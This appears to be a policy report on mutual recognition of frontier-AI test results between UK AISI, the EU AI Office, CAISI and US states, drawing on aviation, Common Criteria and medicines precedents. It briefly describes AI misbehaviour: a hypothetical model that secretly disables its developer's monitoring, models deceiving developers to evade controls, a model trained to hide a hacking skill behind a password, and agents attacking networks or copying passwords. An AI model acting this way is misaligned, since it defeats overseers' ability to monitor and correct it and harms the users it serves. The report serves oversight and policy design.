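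The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021, about ten weeks later. The two authorities agreed on most of the repairs but not all of the operating rules. For example, EASA let pilots pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning, and barred them from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings.

The FAA commissioned an international panel, with members from nine other aviation authorities including EASA and China's, to examine how the original certification had gone wrong. The panel reported in 2019 that Boeing's submissions had not presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function for evaluation. The FAA had also delegated much of the work to Boeing's own staff, so foreign authorities that relied on the FAA were relying partly on Boeing, whether or not they realised it.

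After the 737 MAX crashes, EASA could stop relying on the FAA for that one aircraft while the agreement continued for everything else. The crashes are often described as a failure of mutual recognition, and the original validation did fail. But EASA could withdraw selectively because it had its own engineers, the legal power to ban the MAX from European airspace and enough access to the design to review it. UK AISI has the engineers but, as the Mythos 5.1 episode showed, neither the legal power nor assured access.

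### Security products and the intelligence agencies that certify them

Governments also recognise each other's security certificates for computer products such as firewalls, smart cards and disk-encryption software. The certificates are based on a shared set of evaluation rules, the Common Criteria. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement dates from 1998 and has about thirty member governments, some of which issue certificates while the rest only accept them. A private laboratory licensed by a member government examines the product, and a government body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

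In the United States, the NSA runs that government body. Canada and Australia also give the job to their signals-intelligence agencies, as Britain did for many years. The arrangement is therefore the closest test of whether recognition can survive a connection to espionage, and recognition has lasted for more than 25 years.

Members build trust by observing each other. Before a government can issue recognised certificates, experts from other members watch it handle real evaluations, and they repeat the check periodically. The issuing bodies also publish a report with each certificate, so a buyer in another country can read what the laboratory examined.

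The members agreed to recognise only the less demanding evaluations. The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels. At level 1 the laboratory mostly checks that the product works as described, and at level 7 the developer has to support the design with formal mathematics. Until 2014, members accepted each other's certificates up to level 4. Since then the limit has generally been level 2, though it is still level 4 for products evaluated against a specification that members wrote together for that type of product. A smaller group of European governments agreed to accept each other's certificates at higher levels, up to level 7 for smart cards.

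A government may also refuse to recognise a certificate when it plans to use the product to protect classified information, but only for that use. For example, a defence ministry can reject a foreign-certified firewall for its secret network while the same government's tax office accepts it.

In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden led to reports that the NSA had weakened a method for generating random numbers that NIST had published as a standard. NIST advised people to stop using it. This gave foreign governments a strong reason to distrust American security certification, but the members still signed a revised arrangement in 2014. The leaks do not explain its lower ceiling, because the members had been planning that since 2012, mainly to get results that different laboratories could reproduce.

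The same leaks did end a different kind of recognition, in data protection. In 2000 the EU had accepted the American Safe Harbor system as adequate protection for Europeans' personal data. Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe how European officials came to accept private American certifiers once the US Federal Trade Commission backed them. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the EU's decision because American law let intelligence agencies obtain the data on a scale that the court considered incompatible with European rights. It struck down the replacement in 2020 for similar reasons.

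Europeans relied on the Americans for different things in the two cases. A firewall certificate is a claim about a product, and a buyer can check much of it, whereas Safe Harbor was a promise to protect data, which the intelligence agencies' own conduct broke. A CAISI report on whether a model can attack a network resembles the certificate. A US government promise to tell allies about every dangerous capability it finds, including those the NSA wants to use, would be much more like Safe Harbor.

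### China's position, and what rivals do instead

Countries have clearly found it easier to share the criteria than to trust each other's evaluators. China's national standard is based on the same criteria, but China is not a member of the arrangement and runs its own certification. Around 2008 it announced compulsory certification for 13 types of security product, and foreign companies feared they would have to reveal their source code. After the United States, the EU and Japan objected, China limited the requirement to government purchases.

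Chinese companies can still have products certified in member countries, and Huawei obtained certificates from European bodies for some of its network equipment. The British government still ordered Huawei's equipment removed from the country's 5G networks in 2020. Ministers were worried about the supplier and about American sanctions on its chips, and certifying individual products could not resolve either concern.

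Rivals have more often relied on inspection. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare five security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and find that verification was vital to the nuclear and chemical inspectorates. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such system, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. But inspections between rivals are also fragile. Russia halted American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022, and later cited Western support for Ukraine as its main reason for suspending the treaty.

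### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules encourage recognition without requiring it. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers goods, governments should consider accepting foreign rules as equivalent if those rules meet the same objectives. Where possible, they should also accept the results of foreign conformity assessment (the testing and certification that show whether a product meets a rule), provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are as reliable as their own.

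Article VII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) lets a government recognise the education, experience, licences or certification that a supplier obtained abroad. A government that does this for one country must give other interested WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate a similar agreement or show that their own system deserves recognition. If the EU accepted British certification of AI developers, for example, China could ask for such an opportunity, but the EU could still refuse to recognise Chinese certification after considering its case.

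Which trade rules apply therefore depends on whether access to a model counts as a good or a service. A robot with a model inside it is a good, and the rules on technical barriers would cover its safety tests. A subscription to a model on a remote server looks much more like a service. Article VII is about suppliers, so it fits a certificate for Anthropic better than a test result for Mythos. The duty to treat foreign and domestic suppliers alike applies only to services that a government has listed in its commitments. Downloaded weights are harder to classify, because WTO members have never agreed how to treat digital products delivered without a physical carrier.

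Both sets of rules have security exceptions. A government may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and it may take measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in certain circumstances, including a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether the exceptions apply. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, and in 2022 panels rejected American security arguments for tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to a body that had been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so the 2022 rulings had no binding effect. A government that stopped recognising foreign AI tests on security grounds would therefore face little risk from the WTO.

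### Would today's AI testers qualify?

The 2017 medicines annex lists what an authority must have before another authority will rely on it. Nobody has proposed applying this list to AI, but four of its criteria show how far the current AI bodies are from the position of the FDA and its European counterparts.

| Criterion in the medicines annex | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
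| Legal authority to inspect | No | No | Yes |
| Ethical management of conflicts of interest | Open to doubt, since it must also resist foreign regulation of American technology | Fewer obvious conflicts, since it mostly tests foreign models | Supervises European as well as foreign developers |
| Sufficient resources | $10–15 million a year | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Still building its testing capacity |
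| Tools to protect the public | None of its own | None | Restrictions, recalls and fines |

No body comfortably meets all four criteria. The most important developers are based in CAISI's home country, but CAISI has the weakest case for passing an FDA-style assessment.

The earlier agreements also depended on fairly settled methods. Inspectors had decades of experience with good manufacturing practice before 2017. A factory usually changes little in the months after an inspection, but a developer can change a model's safeguards overnight. The Common Criteria members responded to a milder version of this problem by narrowing what they recognised and writing specifications together, which suggests that governments could start with a few well-understood tests.

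Incentives may be the harder problem. Both sides of the medicines agreement had factories to inspect and too few inspectors, so recognizing each other's inspections let each move staff to riskier sites elsewhere. Frontier AI looks more like electrical safety, because nearly all the leading Western models are American. CAISI would gain little from European tests of European models, but it could gain a good deal from European tests of American ones, since the AI Office can demand access that CAISI has to request. Developers might also press for recognition to avoid facing the same questions from several governments, a pressure OSHA never felt.

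## How US states already defer to equivalent federal rules, and whether they could recognise foreign ones

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois each let a developer count compliance with a suitable federal rule as compliance with part of the state law, or in Illinois possibly all of it. This is a limited form of recognition, and none of the three laws extends it to foreign rules.

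### Which federal rules a state may accept

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. It need not require reports to California.

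A developer that wants to use the federal rule declares this to the office. From then on, it meets California's reporting duty by meeting the federal one, and if it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation, which the office must do once the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

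The clause in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) is almost identical, but it requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets stricter conditions for the federal rule but gives more relief to a developer that follows it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
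| Who decides | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency, consulting the attorney general |
| State duties that a federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially the whole act |
| Extra condition | None | Copies of federal reports go to the state at the same time | The federal rule must also require independent audits |

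The Illinois agency must ("shall") designate at least one federal document, while designation is optional ("may") in the other two states. But no federal law requires audits of frontier developers, so the agency can't yet meet this obligation. The scope of a designation is also unclear, because the act deems a developer compliant with "this Act" to the extent that it meets the federal standards. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* takes this to cover only the corresponding state duties, which is the more natural reading. Under a broader reading, a developer could argue that a federal audit rule excused it from Illinois's annual filing and fee.

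California's act does not define "substantially equivalent". Deadlines are easy to compare, since 72 hours is stricter than California's 15 days, but the types of incident covered are harder to compare. California developers must report harm from a catastrophe, and deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A federal rule with a 72-hour deadline that left out deception would be stricter than California's on timing but weaker on coverage. "Substantially" allows for small differences, but omitting a whole type of incident is probably too large a difference.

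A federal rule could easily cover more than California's does. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so California's reporting duty would probably not have applied unless they had deceived OpenAI in the way the act describes.

### One incident, three states

Suppose that in 2027 the federal government requires developers to report the same incidents as California does, but to CAISI within 72 hours. It also copies California's duty to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk. The Office of Emergency Services designates the federal rule, and a large developer declares that it will use that rule. On Monday 1 March, the company's engineers discover that a model they use internally has been switching off their monitoring software and hiding this. The company reports the incident to CAISI on Wednesday.

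California has to treat the company as having met the state's reporting duty, even though the state's own office has received no report. If the company had waited until Friday, it would have missed the federal deadline, and the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty. Friday would have been well within California's 15 days, but the company gave up that longer deadline when it chose the federal rule.

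The company must still meet its other duties under the California act. It must publish and follow its safety framework, and publish a report on each new model. It must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. California might therefore first hear about the deceptive model weeks after CAISI did.

If New York had designated the same federal rule, the company would have to send New York a copy on Wednesday. Illinois could not designate the rule, because the rule does not require independent audits, so the company would have to report separately to the Illinois agency and attorney general within 72 hours.

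This deference is one-way. A developer cannot satisfy the federal rule by following California's, and federal officials have promised California nothing in return. California accepts only the federal rule as a substitute for its own, and has not committed to accepting federal test results. If CAISI examined the deceptive model and called it harmless, the state could disagree.

### Could a voluntary or secret federal process qualify?

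A voluntary process could qualify in California and New York, because both states accept guidance documents that merely state a standard. But once a developer had declared that it would follow the guidance, breaking it would violate state law, so California could enforce a standard that the federal government had left optional.

A secret process almost certainly could not qualify, because the state has to compare the federal standard with its own, and a court might later have to decide whether a developer had met the federal one. California agencies also normally have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before they adopt it. The White House's unpublished framework would probably fail even if officials published it, because its known parts cover reviews before a model's release, not incident reports.

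If the president's Super Intelligence Force published its recommendations on incident reporting as federal guidance, California could consider designating that guidance as equivalent to its own rules. Until then, states have little to designate.

### Could a state accept evidence prepared for the EU?

California's office cannot designate the EU's Code of Practice, because its power covers only federal documents. The legislature would have to amend the law, and an Illinois bill shows how easily it could do so. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would have protected developers from liability for catastrophic harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a broadly similar protocol could have met those conditions by agreeing to be bound by safety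 requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

The bill was also one-way deference, because it required nothing from the EU in return. It was rather careless too, because a developer only had to agree to the European requirements to gain the protection. The clause did not expressly withdraw that protection if the European Commission later found that the developer had broken them.

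The bill's other route was an agreement to let a federal agency test the developer's models. The agreement had to allow the government to release information about its evaluations of models already on the market, so a wholly secret review would not have qualified. The law that Illinois enacted in July came from a different bill and mentions only federal rules.

Developers can already reuse much of their European paperwork without any such clause. California accepts a transparency report that forms part of a larger document, and it requires a developer's safety framework to describe how the developer incorporates international standards. A company could write one framework for both the EU and California, but it would have to publish more of it than the EU requires, since the Code's signatories give their full documents to the AI Office in confidence. California's attorney general could also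 still find a risk assessment inadequate after the AI Office had accepted it.

### Foreign auditors in California and Illinois

A state can also accept assessments done by foreign assessors. California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of these, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the agency has judged competent to assess AI risks. The enacted text appears on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 813* (2026). An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, but the enacted law does not.

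SB 813 does not require these organisations to be American, so a British nonprofit could apply. The agency must also consider existing international auditing standards when it writes the criteria. UK AISI would have more difficulty because the law defines an auditor as a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation, and a government department is not obviously any of these.

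The law also directs the agency to avoid duplication, where practicable, by allowing the use of audits and reports prepared for "substantially similar requirements". This provision applies only to the section on designating auditors, but it is not limited to federal requirements, so it might allow European evidence. A German auditor might cite a European assessment of its competence in its application, but it is not clear that a developer could use a European audit in place of anything California's frontier law requires.

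SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an auditor, either. Its main practical effect may be in court. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with California AI law must register first, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Foreign firms can register on the same terms as American ones and may cite standards from the International Organization for Standardization. But accountants licensed in California can satisfy some of the requirements through their existing professional rules, which a firm licensed only in Paris could not do.

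Registration does not show that an auditor is competent, because the state lists what auditors say about themselves and must publish a disclaimer that it does not endorse them. AB 1405's independence rule also became weaker before the bill passed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. A foreign regulator deciding whether to rely on a Californian audit would have good reason to prefer the earlier version.

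Illinois may offer foreign auditors more work than California because it requires annual audits. Its law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent but sets no nationality requirement. A European firm could therefore examine a developer for both Illinois and the EU in one visit, although it would have to check compliance with two sets of rules. An export order like the one against Anthropic in June could still prevent the firm's staff from accessing the model, even if state law allowed the audit.

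### When acceptance becomes an agreement

A state can decide on its own to read European documents with few constitutional problems. An agreement with the European Commission would raise more, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and its Compact Clause requires the consent of Congress for "any Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power.

Read literally, the Compact Clause would cover even the most informal memorandum. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the Supreme Court read it more narrowly, as requiring Congress's consent only for agreements that increase the states' power at the expense of federal supremacy. That case concerned a boundary between two states, and the Court has said much less about agreements with foreign governments.

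In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), the Supreme Court considered whether similar banking laws in two states amounted to a compact. It looked for a joint body, promises that depended on the other state's actions, and limits on each state's freedom to repeal its law. A California statute that accepted EU audit reports would have none of these features, but a mutual recognition agreement would have at least one, because each side's promises would depend on the other's actions.

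Even so, California has won a case about an arrangement like this. It links its carbon market with Quebec's, so a company in either place can comply using emission allowances issued by the other. The first Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing that the link was an unlawful treaty or compact and interfered with foreign policy. A federal district court rejected all these arguments in 2020, and the Biden administration later abandoned the appeal. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it is the most useful precedent for a state that wants to recognise foreign AI audits. The court gave weight to California's freedom to leave the arrangement, so an AI agreement would be legally safer if the state were also free to leave it.

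An agreement to exchange incident reports would face a simpler obstacle in state law. California and Illinois list the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as permitted recipients of the reports, but no foreign regulators. New York gives its office discretion to send reports to "other governmental entities", which could include the EU AI Office.

### What the president's foreign policy can displace

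Courts can also strike down a state law because it conflicts with the president's foreign policy, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. The leading case is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. President Clinton had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a German foundation and a voluntary international commission. The agreement did not forbid state laws, but the Supreme Court struck down California's law 5–4 because it interfered with the president's approach.

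The parallel is uncomfortable for California, which again requires companies to disclose information while the president prefers voluntary cooperation. But the cases differ in two ways. Clinton had signed an agreement with a foreign government, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court placed *Garamendi* in a narrow line of cases about settling claims through such agreements. An executive order on voluntary domestic testing is much weaker support for displacing a state law. California also had little connection with insurance sold in pre-war Europe, whereas several frontier developers have their headquarters in the state.

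A state that only reads European evidence is therefore fairly safe from legal challenge. The Justice Department would have a much stronger case against a state that promised the Commission it would act on European findings against American companies while the president was threatening the EU over its fines on those companies.

### What Congress could override

The president has already tried to discourage state AI laws through an executive order of December 2025, which relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The order does not itself override any state law (JD Supra, *From Transparency to Oversight*), so the administration still has to win in court or act through an agency.

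Congress can override state laws expressly. Even when a federal law does not do so, a court may find that a state law conflicts with it, which lawyers call implied pre-emption. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) argues that the equivalence clauses make such a finding less likely, because a developer that follows the federal rule can also satisfy the state. This argument is persuasive for incident reporting but less so for duties outside the clauses, such as California's requirement to publish a safety framework. No equivalence clause can save a state law that Congress has expressly overridden, and California's act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

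OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would base a national law on what the California, New York and Illinois laws have in common, then override state laws on the same frontier risks. OpenAI has an interest in facing one regulator instead of several, but its plan would also add duties. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, though it could not block them, and annual audits would follow common standards so that several jurisdictions could use the same audit.

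Much would then depend on who approves the auditors. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify the firms that carry out separate technical assessments. Under either plan, a European firm would need approval from a federal government that has promised to resist foreign regulation of American technology. Under Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, a state with rules stricter than the federal ones could still decide which foreign evidence to accept.

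## How a recognition agreement for frontier models would work

If UK AISI reported that a new American model could take over a small company's network, the EU AI Office could accept the finding and save weeks of work. It could also accept results from any private evaluator that the British government approves, accept a British conclusion that the developer had met its obligations, or withdraw the model in Europe because Britain had acted against it. Each of these steps requires more trust than the one before, so a recognition agreement has to state which ones it covers.

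### Results, evaluators, compliance and enforcement

A test result is the easiest thing to accept, because the AI Office has to believe only that UK AISI measured one ability of one model correctly, and it can check the logs. A mistake by UK AISI would affect only that model. Thurnherr and colleagues propose recognising evaluation results, and the standard summary Christoph wants would make those results easier to compare.

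Accepting an accredited evaluator means accepting tests that nobody has run yet, so the AI Office would have to trust the British government to choose good evaluators and remove bad ones. Evaluators who need a developer's goodwill have a reason to be lenient, and NPR describes a lopsided relationship in which they work without uniform rules and face potential conflicts of interest. Christoph wants the European Commission to endorse minimum conditions for outside evaluators and begin defining an accreditation process that a newcomer could complete within six months. Independent verification organisations, the auditors covered by California's SB 813, also appear in drafts of two federal bills, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous checking of developers' claims, systems and practices by outsiders with deep, secure access.

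A finding of compliance combines facts with a legal judgement about whether the developer did enough to reduce the risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers also make judgements about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. An authority that accepted a foreign finding of compliance would accept many such choices at once.

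Martijn Rasser comes close to proposing recognition at this level in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (July 2026), which calls for a statutory American agency to review the security of frontier models, with new emergency powers and a path towards mutual recognition with allies. Allies would still have to decide whether to accept the agency's measurements, its judgements or both.

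If the EU recognised British enforcement decisions, officials in London could remove a model from the European market. European voters could not dismiss those officials, and the developer might have to challenge them in a British court. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a close allied partnership to evaluate AI threats and give regulators relevant information, but it still leaves regulation to each country.

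As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted any of these four kinds of recognition for frontier models. The Seoul Statement of 2024 promised "complementarity and interoperability" between national institutes, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* notes that it defined no specific mechanisms. The US–British memorandum of 2024 (ITPro, *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*) and the newer British–Australian agreement (UK AISI, *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute*) help governments understand each other's tests but do not commit them to accepting the results.

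### What the EU's AI Act allows

The AI Act already has a clause on foreign assessors, but that clause does not cover frontier models. Article 39, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, concerns "notified bodies", the organisations that EU countries designate to check certain high-risk AI systems before sale. A foreign body may do the same work if the EU has an agreement with its country and the body meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or an equivalent standard.

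Article 39 of the EU AI Act is in the chapter on high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 39*), and the Act's definition of conformity assessment covers only the requirements for those systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 39*). The duties for general-purpose models are in a different chapter, and the Commission supervises their developers directly. Under an Article 39 agreement, a British laboratory might certify a face-recognition system built on GPT-6 Astra, but it could not certify Astra itself.

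The AI Office can still use a British report. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model if, among other grounds, the developer's documents do not contain enough information to judge compliance. If those documents include results from a good British test, the AI Office may not need to run its own.

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, would find it harder to make a binding promise never to repeat British tests. In 1994 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's attempt to conclude an antitrust agreement with the United States, because only the Council, where national governments sit, could conclude it. The AI Office would therefore do better to begin with a non-binding arrangement stating when it normally expects to rely on UK AISI.

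Confidentiality is another problem. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. It lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if an arrangement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. UK AISI tests models but is not a regulator, so it may not qualify. Article 78 does not restrict what UK AISI sends to Brussels, which depends mainly on its agreements with developers. UK AISI could therefore send detailed reports and receive much thinner ones.

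### One model, from London to Brussels

Suppose Britain and the EU have a working recognition agreement, and an American developer plans to release a model called Alder in both places in May 2028. This example is invented, but testers and regulators already face the problems it illustrates.

The arrangement covers the results of agreed hacking tests on an identified version of a model. It does not cover any general verdict that a model is safe, or tests involving biological or chemical weapons, whose details both governments want to keep secret.

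Before the arrangement took effect, each side assessed the other, as the medicine regulators had done. AI Office staff watched UK AISI run two evaluations and read the logs of three older ones, and British staff did the same in Brussels. Both bodies declared their links to defence agencies, which Thurnherr and colleagues say the two should keep in mind. Each then gave the other a model trained to hide a hacking skill unless the user typed a password, and the testers had to find the skill without the password. Laboratories that analyse blood or drinking water routinely take similar blind tests.

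In March, UK AISI tests Alder with its safeguards switched off, and the model takes over a simulated network in 4 of 20 attempts. The developer includes the British report in the documents it sends the AI Office before release. UK AISI separately sends a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, so the AI Office can tell whether the developer has removed a page. The AI Office receives the settings and logs, but the working attack code stays in London, where two vetted European officials can examine it. Thurnherr (2025) supports this kind of division in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, arguing that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the wider network, withhold others and judge the rest case by case.

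The AI Office has 20 working days to object. It can reject the result if, for example, the developer has changed the model or the logs are incomplete, but it has to give reasons. If it does not object, it accepts that this version succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts and does not repeat the test.

If Alder had failed all 20 attempts, the AI Office would have learned much less, because a model with a 14 percent chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 20 about one time in twenty. Under the arrangement, the AI Office can therefore treat a British warning as an immediate reason to investigate, but a reassuring British result only saves it from repeating that particular test.

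The AI Office then decides what to do about Alder under European law. It thinks the safeguards are too weak and wants the developer to improve them. Article 93 lets it require such a change only after an evaluation under Article 92, so it opens one and uses the British result as its main evidence. Recognition means it does not have to repeat the test, but the legal procedure still requires it to examine the evidence itself and hear the developer. The British government has no comparable power and accepts the developer's original plan.

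In July, an Alder agent at a bank in Milan copies customers' passwords during a routine task. The developer has to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but no British law requires it to tell UK AISI. The arrangement therefore requires the AI Office to warn UK AISI within 72 hours about serious incidents with any model whose British test it accepted. Article 78 preserves the Commission's ability to issue cross-border warnings, so the AI Office could probably send an alert even if it had to keep the developer's file confidential.

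UK AISI investigates and finds a fault in its simulated network that had made attacks harder than they should have been. The AI Office stops accepting results from that network but continues to accept UK AISI's other tests, much as European aviation regulators stopped relying on the FAA only for the 737 MAX. It also reviews three other models that UK AISI had tested on the same network. The AI Office resumes accepting the network's results after European staff have watched a new run on the repaired version.

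Either side can leave the arrangement with six months' notice, or immediately in an emergency. The notice period is useful only if the AI Office still has engineers who can take over the testing. Zelikow and colleagues similarly argue that government institutes relying on companies' own evaluations do not have to duplicate the costly work, but must be able to judge its quality.

### The cost of giving up a second test

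A second test costs money, but it can catch dangerous models that the first one missed. If each test misses 10 percent of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, an authority that relies on one test will miss an average of ten out of every 100 dangerous models, while one that uses both will miss an average of one (0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent). These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows what share of dangerous models a real test would miss.

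The assumption that the mistakes are independent is probably too generous. If both institutes use the same simulated network, both could overlook a model that is good at attacking some other kind of network. The share of dangerous models that both tests miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the share that each test misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that the tests always miss the same models. For p = 10 percent:

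| Correlation | Missed by both tests | Extra share missed by relying on one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 9 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5 percentage points |
| 1 | 10% | None |

Shared methods make a foreign result easier to accept. They also reduce the loss from dropping the second test, but only because a second test using the same methods gives less protection. This is another reason to standardise reports but not methods, as Christoph recommends. Thurnherr and colleagues also see a case for having both institutes interpret the same results separately when the methods are uncertain.

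Spot checks recover some of the lost protection. If the AI Office retests a random 20 percent of models and its mistakes are independent of UK AISI's, the overall miss rate falls from 10 to 8.2 percent. If it instead retests the 20 percent that look riskiest, and these include 60 percent of the dangerous models, the miss rate falls to 4.6 percent. But if the two bodies' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the same selection lowers the rate only to 7.3 percent. The AI Office should therefore use different tests from UK AISI's for its spot checks where it can.

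Spot checks can also reveal that a partner's work has got worse, but they take a long time to do so. If UK AISI's miss rate was 10 percent, the AI Office would expect to find about one wrongly passed model among ten dangerous models it retested. If the rate had risen to 30 percent, it would expect to find about three. Coming across ten dangerous models could take years. Blind tests with specially prepared models, like the one in the Alder example, would give an answer much sooner.

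Recognition can improve safety when there are too few testers. Suppose Britain and the EU can each test ten models a year, and developers release twenty, all equally likely to be dangerous. If both authorities test the same ten, about half of the dangerous models will escape detection because the other ten go untested. If they divide the twenty between them and accept each other's results, only the 10 percent of dangerous models that a single test misses will escape. The advantage shrinks if the ten that both would have tested are clearly the riskiest. It disappears if a finance ministry cuts the AI Office's budget because the office needs to run fewer tests.

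### What good design can and cannot fix

Critics could object that recognition encourages companies to go wherever the rules are weakest. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain in *AI regulation* why this is easier for digital services than for physical goods, which officials can stop at a port. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on fair-use law, and offered the search service in Europe. Countries may welcome such companies, as Ireland did with low taxes and light regulation, because they gain jobs and exports while other countries bear part of the cost. An AI developer could similarly look for the most lenient tester and use its report everywhere.

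An agreement can reduce this risk by recognising foreign measurements but not foreign thresholds. A developer would then gain nothing from a British view that 4 successes in 20 are acceptable, because the AI Office would apply its own limit. The agreement could also require developers to disclose every official test they began, including any they stopped, so that they could not hide a bad result from a stricter institute. But an institute that depends on developers' consent may still feel pressure to run fewer attempts or choose easier tasks. There is no sign that UK AISI has done this, but Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 shows that a developer can leave the institute out. Only a legal right of access would fully remove that pressure.

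Secret findings are harder to deal with. If American officials tell the AI Office that a model is dangerous but keep the test classified, the AI Office cannot judge the test or easily use it in a case against the developer. Mandatory American vetting might not end the secrecy, since Third Way's plan for it would have evaluators consult agencies that hold classified information. A sensible rule would let a secret warning prompt an investigation but never count as a recognised result. The AI Office would then run its own test of the danger the Americans described.

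The AI Office can check an American warning with its own tests if the Americans can say roughly where to look and the office has the model and the necessary skills. It can't do this if even the type of attack is secret, perhaps because the NSA wants to use it. A smaller country with no testers of its own has to either trust the warning or ignore it.

CAISI's tests are voluntary, so passing one does not show that a developer has met a legal duty. This is a good reason for the EU not to recognise American findings of compliance, but it matters less for test results, because a model's success rate is the same whether the developer submitted it voluntarily or was legally required to. The EU could accept the results and still apply all of its own legal requirements to developers.

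Under voluntary testing, developers decide what to submit. A company worried about a model could delay the test, restrict the testers' access or decline altogether, and the EU would then have no result to recognise. Voluntary testing therefore produces the most evidence about cooperative developers, whose models may be the ones regulators have least reason to fear. Rasser's statutory agency could correct this if Congress gave it a right of access. The AI Office already has such a right, and UK AISI would need an act of Parliament to get one.

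Governments might also invoke national security selectively, for example to reject a warning about a domestic company. Trade law would offer little protection, as the disputes over steel and aluminium tariffs showed. An agreement could require a government to explain each refusal in writing to a joint committee. It could also make each exception expire after 30 days unless a minister renewed it, and require publication of how often each side had used one. If Britain rejected only warnings about British companies, the pattern would soon be visible.

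Visibility may not be enough to restrain a government that cares more about its leading developer than about embarrassment. That government can renew the exception every month, and its partner can retaliate only by withdrawing recognition, which makes both countries' evidence worse. An agreement between Britain and the EU also would not have stopped the American export order of June 2026, which, as written, covered the British testers. It could at least have required Britain and the EU to keep sharing the results they already had.

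### Britain, a wider alliance and China

Britain and the EU are the most natural pair to start with, because UK AISI's testing experience and the AI Office's legal powers complement each other. They also have some practice in recognition, since their 2020 trade agreement covers inspections of medicine factories, though it includes no general agreement on conformity assessment.

The exchange could still be unequal. The AI Office would get test results it could use immediately, whereas Britain would mainly want access to models like Mythos 5.1, which the AI Office could not grant just because it had access itself. The two could run a joint evaluation if the developer agreed, or the AI Office might be able to appoint British specialists as independent experts under Article 92. A narrow British law naming a frontier AI regulator would also help, because that regulator could receive confidential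 files under Article 78. If the EU adopts Hungary's proposal, reported by Martino Lena, to place European safety teams inside frontier laboratories, it will need British results less than it does now.

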